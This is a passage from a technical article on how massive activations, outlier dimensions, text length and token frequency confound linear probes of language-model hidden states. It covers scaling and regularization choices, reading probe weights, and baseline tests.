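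Dropping the first token removes the spike, but the average of a coordinate that changes steadily along the text still depends on the text's length. The table compares the average for the spike with that for a coordinate that rises by 0.01 at each token.

| Tokens in the text | Spike of 1,000 at the first token | Steady rise of 0.01 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.105 |
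| 200 | 5 | 1.005 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.005 |

The spike mainly distinguishes short texts from each other, and the steady rise mainly distinguishes long ones. Both columns are calculated, so the researcher still has to measure how often real coordinates rise this steadily in each model.

### When the final period is also the first

Many probes read only the last token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most probes for truth do this, so for a statement such as "Boston is in the US." they rely on the period. The probes in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also read the last token, generally a punctuation mark, in six models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

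In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline has a massive activation, so the final period of a statement that stands alone should have one. If another sentence precedes the statement, that sentence's period should have it instead. This is an inference from where massive activations occur, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on a probe.

The difference in magnitude would be large. Sun, Chen and colleagues list the four largest magnitudes in one LLaMA2-7B example as 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio of the first to the second is about 1.7, as is the ratio of the third to the fourth. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the spiking coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios across tokens, so 802 and 477 are presumably the values of the same two coordinates at the period or newline.

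If a researcher takes true statements from running text and writes false ones as isolated sentences, one coordinate would be near 802 for the false statements and near zero for the true ones, and a probe could separate the classes with that coordinate alone. If every statement stands alone, the coordinate is nearly constant and doesn't help to separate the classes. But it can still cause errors later if the probe lacks the constant $b$. A weight of 0.002 on a coordinate that is always 802 adds 1.6 to every score, just as $b$ would. When someone then applies the probe to a statement with a sentence before it, the 1.6 disappears and the score shifts for reasons unrelated to truth. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes without $b$, although those read the tokens that follow an instruction.

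The risk varies between models. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token, so the final period isn't affected. Mistral-7B and Phi-2 have them at several kinds of delimiter and some common words. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that in one layer of OLMo, many heads attend to both the first token and the first delimiter, even when the words of the test phrase are in random order. Su and colleagues found attention sinks at periods, commas and words like "the" in newer models that mix two kinds of attention. An attention sink can exist without a massive activation, so these sink results only suggest which tokens to check for one.

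Two studies of truth probes come close to testing the inference. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed unrelated sentences or random characters before a statement and found that this often changed the output of probes on LLaMA2 and OLMo models. The first-period effect probably doesn't explain this, because the probes were applied at the word "correct" or "incorrect", not at the final period, and each prompt opened with an introductory line that had its own period or newline.

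*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained at a final period and at a final colon had very similar weight vectors $w$, especially in later layers. But similar weights don't guarantee similar scores. If a massive activation adds the same amount to every training example, it mostly changes the bias $b$, which a comparison of weight vectors leaves out. Training a probe at one token and testing it at the other would be a stronger check.

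### Classes that use words of different frequency

Token frequency can predict the label even without massive activations. Suppose one class consists of children's stories and the other of legal texts, and the average log frequency of their tokens differs by 0.4 standard deviations. A coordinate that has a correlation of 0.5 with log frequency then differs between the classes by about 0.2 of its standard deviation. If the classes are the same size and the values are normally distributed, the best threshold on this coordinate classifies a single token correctly only 54% of the time.

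Averaging over tokens makes the classes much easier to separate, because it reduces the variation within each class without changing the difference between their means. If tokens vary independently, averaging 25 of them cuts the standard deviation to a fifth and raises accuracy to 69%. Averaging 100 raises it to 84%. The gain would be smaller in real texts, where neighbouring words aren't independent, but a correlation that seems negligible for single tokens can still matter for whole texts.

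In the last layer of a decoder, the frequency of the next word matters too. When Macocco and colleagues set all but the 12 outlier dimensions of Llama-3-8B's last layer to zero, the model predicted the word "in" for 15,172 of 50,000 passages. If the examples of one class stop just before a common word and those of the other stop before a name, these dimensions could separate the classes, even if the words the probe reads are equally common in both. The link between outlier dimensions and predictions of common words was much weaker in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B.

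### Evidence that probes use outlier dimensions

The clearest evidence comes from *How Do BERT Embeddings Organize Linguistic Knowledge?* (2021), in which Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta trained probes to predict 68 properties of a sentence, such as its length, its share of determiners and the depth of its syntactic tree. They ran 23,943 English sentences through uncased BERT-base and represented each sentence both by the vector of the special opening token and by the average of its word vectors. For each representation, they fitted 816 regressions, one for each property at each layer.

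The regressions used the Lasso, which minimizes

$$\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot h_j-b)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector of sentence $j$ and $y_j$ is the value of the property. The second term penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero, so the probe uses only the remaining coordinates. Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta chose $\lambda$ separately for each property and layer by cross-validation. They found that coordinate 308 kept a nonzero weight far more often than the average coordinate. Coordinate 308 is one of the outlier dimensions that Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues later linked to token frequency.

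Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta suggest that coordinate 308 may be relevant to almost all the properties. A simpler explanation is that many of these properties depend partly on length or frequency. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees and longer links between words, and a sentence with many determiners has many very common words. A coordinate that varies with length or frequency could help predict all these properties without representing syntax. Lasso also favors coordinates with large values, because they need only small weights and so incur a smaller penalty, unless the researcher rescales the inputs first.

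The experiment shows that the probes used coordinate 308, but not how much their accuracy depended on it, because the team didn't remove it and refit the probes. The probes didn't single out 381, the model's other outlier dimension, so extreme values alone may not be enough to make a probe use a dimension.

Luo and colleagues measured how removing outliers by clipping affected linear classifiers trained on averaged sentence vectors for three sentiment tasks. BERT's best accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% on one set of movie reviews and from 86.8% to 86.4% on another. RoBERTa's rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points on all three tasks. The classifiers therefore didn't need the outliers, but they may have used them when they were available and relied on other coordinates with the same information when they weren't. Length and frequency may also have been only weakly related to sentiment in these reviews,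 in which case the outliers wouldn't have helped.

Evidence from decoders is less direct. Rudman and colleagues found that the accuracy of their single-coordinate thresholds rose strongly with the coordinate's variance, but only in models fine-tuned on the task.

No experiment on current decoders seems to have trained a probe on data with a known imbalance in length or frequency and then removed the outlier dimensions. The nearest results suggest that some probes pick up more than these signals. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes 50 probes that predict success or failure from hidden states along a chain of thought in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It compares them with probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The comparison probes could learn only how often each position led to success. All 50 original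 probes had a higher AUROC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure. The average gap was 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, which is too large for position alone to explain.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that a probe given only the norm of the hidden state at the last prompt token performed near chance in seven models. Such a probe should have detected a massive activation that appeared at that token in only one class. Neither study tests averages over whole texts, where, by the arithmetic, the norm signal should be strongest.

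### Choosing which tokens to read

When averaging hidden states across tokens, the simplest precaution is to leave out the first token. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, did this at every layer of Gemma-3-27B because of massive activations and attention sinks. If the first token is a fixed BOS in a decoder, leaving it out loses no information about the text, because its hidden state contains none. If the input opens with an ordinary word, the average loses that word.

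It's better to keep the BOS token in the model's input and exclude it when averaging the saved hidden states. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the BOS from the input eliminated massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models but left smaller ones in three Gemma-3 models. Every Gemma model tested also became worse at predicting text without the BOS.

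Excluding tokens with very large norms, as in the search for outlier dimensions, also removes spikes at later tokens. In the models with mixed attention that Su and colleagues studied, the token with the largest activation often changes from one layer to the next. If each layer excludes its own set of tokens, a difference between two layers' probes may come from averaging over different tokens. Excluding a token from all layers if it spikes in any of them avoids this but removes more tokens, some of which may matter. For example, a probe for punctuation or sentence boundaries needs periods.

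A probe can read one token from each text instead of averaging over tokens. If it always reads the 20th token, position can't predict the label, but the words at that position still differ in frequency, and texts with fewer than 20 tokens drop out. If it reads the same closing token in every example, such as a colon at the end of a template, that token's frequency is constant, but its position still depends on the length of the text. Using texts of equal length with the same closing token keeps both position and frequency constant. However, this works only if the information the probe needs is present at that token. *The Trilemma of Truth* criticizes the assumption that it is, and recommends letting the probe find the relevant tokens instead. Those tokens again differ in position and frequency, so the examples have to be chosen to balance both across labels.

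A simple possible remedy for the first-period problem is to begin every example with the same short sentence. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, the period of that sentence should then take the massive activation, and every statement's final period should be ordinary. This prediction, too, is based only on where massive activations occur. The added sentence may change the reading in other ways, since Schouten and colleagues' findings suggest sensitivity to unrelated context.

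### Choosing which examples to include

To match the classes, a researcher pairs examples from the two classes that have nearly the same length, the same reading position and a similar average log frequency, and discards any example without a match. Length should be measured in tokens because tokenizers split rare words into more pieces, so two texts with equal word counts can differ in both token count and frequency. For the last layers of a decoder, the pairs should also match on the frequency of the predicted next token.

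The whole distribution of text lengths has to match between classes, not just the average. Suppose every text in one class has 20 tokens, while half the texts in the other have 10 and half have 30. Both classes average 20 tokens, but averaging a single spike of 1,000 over each text's tokens gives 50 for the first class and either 100 or 33 for the second. A threshold at 75 then classifies three quarters of the texts correctly if the classes are equally large.

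Matching can discard much of the data. If the two classes have normally distributed lengths with the same spread and averages one standard deviation apart, exact matching can keep at most 62% of the examples. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, it can keep at most 32%. Matching on each further property reduces the number again. The remaining examples may also be unusual. For example, rare words are part of what makes a text technical, so matching on word frequency keeps the plainest technical texts and the most difficult ordinary ones. A probe trained on these may fail on typical texts.

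Writing or editing the examples avoids some of this loss. For example, grammatically related words that are far apart in natural text also tend to sit in more complex sentences. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used sentences constructed to vary distance and syntactic depth separately, and showed that both strongly affect the accuracy of syntax probes. Constructed sentences are less varied than natural ones, so good results on them may not carry over to natural text.

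In a pilot experiment by Zhu and colleagues, excerpts from one depression questionnaire stood apart from all the others, whatever symptom they described, because the questionnaire used bullet points. The team had a language model rewrite every excerpt in the third person and then checked the results by hand. Such rewriting evens out format and pronouns, but length and word frequency still need to be checked afterwards.

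Holding out whole word types, so that no word occurs in both the training and test sets, stops a probe from scoring well by memorizing individual words. The probe can still use frequency, though. Suppose it has to tell prepositions from nouns, and "of" and "from" occur only in the test set. If it learned from other prepositions to associate high frequency with the class, it will still classify both words correctly. The held-out words therefore need the same matching on log frequency as the rest. The score is also less reliable when a few words account for most of a class, because it then depends heavily on which of them are in the test set.

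Test examples can also be chosen so that their surface cues suggest the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes 220 requests whose wording misleads about which capabilities a model needs to answer them. On the aspect that the wording was meant to disguise, probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 79% of the requests correctly. Three text-based classifiers, including one that saw only which words occurred, managed about 62%. A probe that relied on word frequency alone would be unlikely to gain that much over a classifier that saw the words themselves. The study didn't separate outlier dimensions from the rest. The same design would work for length if one class were longer in the training data and the other were longer in the test data.

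Training a small classifier on only length, position, token type and average log frequency is a useful check before training on hidden states. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* includes a similar baseline that uses only the number of words in the prompt. If the hidden states are averaged over $n$ tokens, the classifier's inputs should include $1/n$, because averaging scales a spike at one token by that factor. If the classifier beats chance on held-out examples, these properties still predict the label in the sample, and an outlier dimension that tracks them can predict it too.

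## Scaling the inputs and regularizing the probe

Even when the examples are well matched, the way a researcher fits a probe can give outlier dimensions too much influence. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, often as many as there are labelled examples, so most researchers add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. If a coordinate has large values, even a tiny weight on it can change the score, so the penalty has little effect on its influence.

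### Why a weight penalty favours large coordinates

Ridge regression shows the effect exactly. It predicts a numerical label $y$, such as +1 for one class and −1 for the other, by minimizing

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-w\cdot h_j)^2+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The second term is the L2 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Suppose that the labels and all the coordinates have a mean of zero, and that the coordinates are uncorrelated with each other. Each weight then has its own equation. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives

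$$(n v_i+\lambda)\,w_i=\sum_j h_{ji}\,y_j,$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of coordinate $i$. Without the penalty, the solution would be $\hat w_i=\sum_j h_{ji}y_j/(n v_i)$. Comparing the two gives

$$w_i=\frac{n v_i}{n v_i+\lambda}\,\hat w_i.$$

With $n=1000$ and $\lambda=1000$, a coordinate with a variance of 10,000 keeps 99.99% of its unpenalized weight, and one with a variance of 1 keeps 50%. Standardization gives both a variance of 1, so both keep 50%.

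If an outlier dimension has no relation to the label, its unpenalized weight is close to zero and stays there under the penalty. But if it is weakly related to the label, through text length or word frequency or by chance in a small sample, the penalized probe keeps nearly all of that relation and loses half of the concept's relation to the label.

*Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, standardizes the inputs because an equal penalty on every weight leaves high-variance dimensions under-regularized. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also standardizes them, but mistakenly claims that high-variance dimensions would otherwise dominate the penalty. Without standardization, these dimensions contribute very little to the penalty, which is why they can dominate the probe.

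Without a penalty, scaling makes no difference to the best linear classifier. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that standardization can't change whether a linear probe with a constant $b$ can separate two classes. But stopping training early acts like a penalty. Under plain gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with step size $\eta$, the weight of a coordinate with variance $v_i$ covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta v_i)^t$ of the distance to its final value in $t$ steps. If an outlier has variance 10,000, the step size must be below 0.0002 for training to converge. At 0.0001, the outlier's weight reaches its final value in one step, while the weight of a coordinate with variance 1 covers less than 10% of the distance in 1,000 steps.

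### When standardization fails

Standardization works poorly when a few extreme tokens determine the standard deviation. Suppose one token in 1,000 has the value 1,000 in some coordinate, and the other tokens' values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The variance over all tokens is about $0.001\times 1000^2$, or 1,000, so the measured standard deviation is about 32. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary values to a standard deviation of about 0.03. If those values encode the concept, the probe's weight on them must be about 32 times larger than without the scaling to have the same effect, which makes the L2 penalty on that weight about 1,000 times larger.

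The spike also harms a least-squares probe directly. Suppose the label equals the coordinate's value at each of the 999 ordinary tokens, so the right weight is 1, but the label at the spike is 0. A weight of 1 would produce an error of 1,000 at the spike, so the least-squares weight is about 0.001, even with no penalty. Logistic regression is less affected if the spike lies on the correct side of the boundary, because the loss there is close to zero.

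How often this matters depends on which tokens the probe reads. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much the norm of the hidden state varies, as a percentage of its mean. The variation was 7% at the last prompt token and 479% over all prompt tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, and 8% and 140% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They attribute much of the difference to the first tokens. In these two models, spikes are therefore a problem for a probe trained on every token, but much less so for one that always reads the last prompt token.

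The table shows how five treatments affect the example above, assuming that the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and the remaining coordinates all have a standard deviation of 1.

| Treatment | Standard deviation of ordinary values | Value at the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize over all tokens | 0.03 | 32 |
| Drop spike tokens, then standardize | 1 | none in training |
| Subtract the median, divide by the interquartile range | 0.74 | 741 |
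| Cap at 3 standard deviations, then standardize | 0.31 | 30 |
| Scale each hidden state to length 1, then standardize | 0.44 | 28 |

Dropping the tokens gives the best scale, but the same filter has to run whenever someone uses the probe. An unfiltered spike would enter the probe as a value of 1,000, so even a weight of 0.01 would add 10 to the score.

Filtering by position alone may not be enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the variance lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states vary most. In GPT-2, with contexts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first position reduces this share from 96.7% to 3.9%. In Pythia-160M, it reduces the share only from 92.4% to 88.2%, and removing special tokens as well makes no difference. Either later tokens in Pythia also have spikes, or ordinary tokens vary a great deal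 in that direction. Filtering by norm would help only in the first case.

Robust scaling uses the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), which a few spikes barely affect. The ordinary values keep a sensible scale, but the spike stays huge. *The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)* (2025), a paper on preparing fusion-energy data, notes as a limitation that robust scaling leaves extreme values unbounded. Capping the values afterwards bounds them. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* caps the five highest-variance dimensions at three standard deviations before computing its variance statistics. In the example, this cap is about 96 because the spike inflates the standard deviation. A cap based on the interquartile range would be much closer to the ordinary values.

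Scaling each hidden state to unit length keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1. It also discards the norm, which seems to matter little for many concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models and found almost no loss of accuracy from unit-length scaling. This held even in Gemma-2-9B-it, where the norm at the last prompt token varies by 53%.

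Unit-length scaling handles outlier dimensions at ordinary tokens less well. Suppose a coordinate is 100 at one token and 0 at another, and the remaining coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The norms are about 119 and 64, so a concept value of 1 becomes 0.008 at the first token and 0.016 at the second. The scaling thus spreads any signal in the outlier to every other coordinate, and later standardization can't undo this because the change differs from token to token.

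A nearly constant coordinate causes the opposite problem, a standard deviation that is too small. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, a statement that stands alone ends in a period with a massive activation of about 802. If this value has a standard deviation of 4 in the training set, the value for a statement that follows another sentence will be about 200 standard deviations below the mean. A weight of 0.01 on the standardized coordinate would then lower that statement's score by 2. Removing such a coordinate before fitting loses little, since it barely varies in the training data.

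### Mean differences, whitening and sparse probes

Researchers also build probes without iterative training. The simplest uses the difference of class means, $w=\mu_1-\mu_0$. A whitened version corrects for the variance and correlation of the coordinates:

$$w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda=0$ this is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

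In the ridge example with two equally large classes, the concept coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and class means of −1 and +1. If the examples are normally distributed, a classifier using only this coordinate gets 84% of them right. The outlier has a standard deviation of 100 and class means that differ by 10, so a classifier using only the outlier gets 52% right. A gap of 10 between the means is easy to get, since chance alone typically produces a gap of about 6 with 500 examples per class.

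| Probe | Outlier's weight if the concept's is 1 (raw units) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, raw | 5 | 52% |
| Difference of means after standardization | 0.001 | 84% |
| Whitened, $\lambda=1$ | 0.001 | 84% |
| Whitened, $\lambda=100$ | 0.05 | 60% |

The raw difference of means ignores variance, so it gives the outlier dimension the larger weight and the concept barely affects the score. Whitening divides each dimension's difference of means by its variance plus $\lambda$, which recovers the concept unless $\lambda$ is far larger than the concept's variance.

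If the classes are equal in size and labeled +1 and −1, a ridge probe fitted to $n$ examples with penalty $\lambda$ points in exactly the same direction as the whitened probe with $\lambda/n$. The last two rows therefore also give the directions of ridge probes fitted to 1,000 examples with penalties of 1,000 and 100,000. Here, L2 logistic regression is also close to the whitened direction under a weak penalty and close to the difference of means under a strong one.

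An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute weights as in the Lasso, can remove the concept from the probe. For uncorrelated coordinates, the Lasso sets a weight to zero when the absolute covariance between the coordinate and the label is below $\lambda/(2n)$. In raw units, the outlier's covariance is 5 and the concept's is 1, so a threshold of 2 keeps the outlier and discards the concept. After standardization, the covariances are 0.05 and 0.71, so a rising threshold removes the outlier first. Starting from zero weights, L1 logistic regression admits coordinates in the same order.

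None of these methods removes a strong confound. Scaling removes only the advantage that the outlier gets from its size. If the outlier's class means differed by two of its standard deviations, as the concept's do, a standardized probe would still give the two coordinates equal influence.

Experiments on real models agree with the arithmetic about the plain difference of means, though they don't isolate outlier dimensions. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared estimators on standardized last-token hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three hallucination datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.834 for the difference of means, 0.920 for LDA with data-driven shrinkage and 0.952 for L2 logistic regression. Because standardization had already equalized the variances, the gap between the difference of means and the other two is probably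 due to correlations between coordinates.

Too much whitening can hurt a probe. When Lee and colleagues fully whitened the hidden states before fitting the L2 logistic probe, the AUROC fell to 0.790. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, including those that contain only noise. For a balanced ridge probe, the penalty then shortens the weight vector without changing its direction, so it can't suppress the noisy directions. Logistic regression presumably has a similar problem.

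In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) ran a test with far more data. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's answer and trained probes to detect whether that word was right.

| Validation AUROC | Gemma-2-2b-it | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, raw | 0.657 | 0.552 | 0.541 |
| L2 logistic, standardized | 0.728 | 0.625 | 0.652 |
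| LDA | 0.767 | 0.656 | 0.696 |

The first two rows differ in both scaling and estimator, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scaling. The ranking also reversed in one test on new data. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, Qwen's difference-of-means probe scored 0.672 and its LDA probe scored 0.595.

The same study shows why rescaling each coordinate separately isn't enough. Bhandari and colleagues increased the shrinkage until LDA ignored correlations and only divided each mean difference by that coordinate's variance. Validation AUROC fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65. Correlated coordinates can share an unwanted signal, which a probe can cancel only by using their correlations.

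Estimating those correlations takes many examples. Bhandari and colleagues calculate that, with 6.5 examples per coordinate, the estimated eigenvalues of an identity covariance matrix would range from 0.37 to 1.94, although the true values are all 1. LDA then gives too much weight to directions whose variance it underestimates. Using 1.22 million examples instead of 20,000 raised the test AUROC by 0.054 in Llama, and with that many examples, shrinkage hardly mattered. Shrinkage mattered so much for Lee and colleagues because they had only about one to six examples per coordinate.

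Difference-of-means vectors can also pick up other differences between the two sets of prompts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the raw mean differences for six properties mostly reflected a single shared signal indicating that the prompt had changed. Trained probes for the same properties were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B.

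More robust averages protect against only some errors. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) scaled each pair's difference vector to unit length before averaging. This improved steering (adding a direction to the hidden states to change the model's output) for 12 of 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, where a few pairs had unusually large differences. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, magnitudes varied less and did not predict a benefit from scaling. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that a robust estimate of the mean withstood many kinds of bad examples, but could make matters worse when the bad examples all pointed the same way. Data in which one class has consistently longer texts resembles this last case.

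### Discarding components before fitting

Some researchers reduce the hidden state to its top principal components before training the probe. This can keep the outlier and discard the concept, because principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance without using the labels. In the two-coordinate example, the outlier accounts for 99.98% of the variance. Keeping enough components to cover 95% of the variance therefore keeps only one, which is almost exactly the outlier, and the best probe on it is right 52% of the time.

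*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) keeps enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance. This rule would reduce the GPT-2 hidden states in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* from 768 dimensions to one, because the first component holds 96.7% of the variance. If the first tokens were excluded, the rule would keep many more components.

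Standardizing before PCA, as *Grounding Probes* does, prevents one coordinate from dominating by size alone. But a large group of correlated coordinates can still fill the top components, and the concept may lie outside them. On standardized hidden states from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Lee and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.795 with five variance-based components and 0.926 with five components from partial least squares, which chooses directions by their covariance with the label. With 100 variance-based components, the average AUROC across all three datasets was 0.929, below the full probe's 0.952. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most baselines at detecting concepts.

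The loss may appear only when the probe is tested on different data. Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on the top components of Gemma-2-2b-it's hidden states, using questions from TriviaQA. With 16 of the 2,304 components, the network kept 72% of the full version's above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA, but its performance on PopQA was not significantly above chance. With 256 components, it did as well on PopQA as the full version.

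### Reading the weights

Weights fitted to standardized inputs have to be converted before anyone applies them to raw hidden states:

$$w_i^{\mathrm{raw}}=\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad b^{\mathrm{raw}}=b-\sum_i\frac{w_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

To convert a probe trained on standardized activations into a steering vector for the original activations, we divide each weight by the standard deviation of its dimension. If PCA comes between standardization and the probe, the weights are first mapped back through the matrix of components, as *Grounding Probes* describes. Skipping the division would greatly exaggerate the outlier dimensions in the steering vector. *Temporal Preference Concepts* avoids this by saving the scaler with each probe and reusing it when extracting the steering direction.

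The standardized weights are a better guide to importance than the raw ones. The absolute value of a standardized weight is $|w_i^{\mathrm{raw}}|\,\sigma_i$, the measure preferred to the contribution $|w_i v_i|$ in the section on finding outliers.

Even a correctly scaled weight doesn't show that a coordinate carries the concept. Suppose an outlier $o$ has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the label, and the concept's coordinate equals $s+0.01\,o$, where $s$ is the concept's signal. A probe can recover $s$ exactly by giving the concept's coordinate a weight of 1 and the outlier a weight of −0.01. A typical change in the outlier then changes its term in the score by 1, but that term only cancels the noise in the concept's coordinate. Clipping the outlier would leave that noise in place and make the probe worse.

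In a 2014 paper on neuroimaging, Haufe and colleagues distinguished such weights from the activation pattern,

$$a=\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w^{\mathrm{raw}}.$$

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. The pattern therefore shows which coordinates vary with the score, while the weights are used to compute it. If $s$ has a variance of 1, the pattern in this example is 1 for the concept's coordinate and 0 for the outlier, which is correct because the outlier carries none of the recovered signal.

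*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the weights and patterns of 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also changed more than the patterns when the probes were refitted on different questions. For the weights, the least similar pair of refits had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

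The pattern and the difference of class means had a median cosine of 0.99, but this is weak evidence that either one represents the concept. For LDA with balanced classes, the two point in the same direction by construction, and for a logistic probe they often nearly do. Both vectors are in raw units, so a few outlier dimensions could produce most of the agreement. Dividing each entry of the pattern by the standard deviations of the coordinate and the score turns it into a correlation and removes this effect. A high correlation between an outlier dimension and the score is a reason to test for position and frequency, though it doesn't prove that the probe relies on either.

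### A default and when to depart from it

*Probing Visual Concepts* notes that most earlier work trained probes on raw hidden states. Several recent studies standardize the hidden states and fit logistic regression with an L2 penalty, but the strength of the penalty varies widely. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) set $\lambda=10$, following an earlier study of deception probes. Other studies report $C$, the inverse of the penalty strength in the scikit-learn library. Bhandari and colleagues use $C=1$, *Temporal Preference Concepts* uses $C=0.1$, and Lee and colleagues use $C=0.001$. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) instead uses linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage on averaged, standardized hidden states, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* fits ridge probes.

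Copying a value of $C$ from another study is risky because $C$ multiplies a loss summed over examples, so its effect depends on how many examples there are. A $C$ of 0.001 with 1,000 examples regularizes as strongly as 0.00001 with 100,000. The choice of $C$ can affect the probe's performance. On instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 by lowering $C$ from 1 to 0.001.

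No published experiment appears to compare standardization, robust scaling and unit length on data that contain massive activations, while keeping the estimator fixed. The models that Lee and colleagues studied do have massive activations, but the team standardized everything and read only the last token. The following default therefore rests partly on arithmetic:

1. Exclude tokens with extreme norms, and apply the same rule when using the probe.
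2. Standardize each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the training set alone.
3. Fit L2 logistic regression and choose the penalty by cross-validation, keeping examples from the same text or question together.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* chooses the penalty in an inner round of cross-validation, so the examples used for the reported score don't influence the choice.

If the probe has to read spike tokens, it is safer to cap values at limits based on the interquartile range, or to scale each activation vector to unit length before standardizing, than to standardize alone. Scaling to unit length is the wrong choice if the concept might depend on the norm, or if an outlier dimension dominates the norm at ordinary tokens.

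The number of examples also matters. Lee and colleagues found that three components from partial least squares beat the full logistic probe with 200 or fewer examples, but the full probe did better with 500 or more. With hundreds of examples per coordinate, LDA needs little or no shrinkage, and it did better than logistic regression in Bhandari and colleagues' validation results.

The difference of means is worth trying for steering even if it detects the concept less well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at steering them. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, the ranking was reversed. They attribute this partly to the data, so a researcher who needs both detection and steering should compare the two directions on each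 task.

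## Testing whether a trained probe reads the concept

Matching the examples and scaling the inputs make it less likely that a probe relies on an outlier dimension, but they can't rule it out. Researchers can also test the finished probe. The easiest tests reuse the saved hidden states, while others need new labels, new examples or further runs of the model. No single test is conclusive, because a probe that relies on a confound can pass nearly all of them.

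Subjects usually come before objects in English sentences, so a probe that labels nouns as subjects or objects could classify most nouns correctly by using an outlier dimension that tracks position.

### A baseline with no hidden states

The simplest test compares the probe with a baseline classifier given only position, text length and log frequency. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it reads the concept, although it still might. If the baseline reaches 80% accuracy and the probe 90%, the probe uses some information beyond those three features, but the 10-point gap doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy depends on them.

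In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. The study also removes length from the hidden states by fitting a straight line to each coordinate and keeping only the remainder:

$$h_i' = h_i - a_i - b_i\,n,$$

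where $n$ is the number of prompt tokens. A probe that beats 0.657 on these remainders has information beyond prompt length.

This regression removes only linear effects of length, so it leaves part of the $1/n$ signal that a first-token spike produces in averaged hidden states. For lengths spread evenly between 10 and 50 tokens, a straight line in $n$ explains 84% of the variance of $1/n$, and the other 16% still depends entirely on length. Adding $1/n$ to the regression removes this remainder. The regression can also remove part of the concept, for example if harder programming tasks have longer prompts.

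The position baseline should be as flexible as the probe. A linear probe combines thousands of coordinates, some of which may respond only to early or late tokens, so it can learn that one class is common in the middle of a text. Logistic regression can't learn this from the position number alone, but it can if the researcher divides positions into bands and gives it each band as a separate feature.

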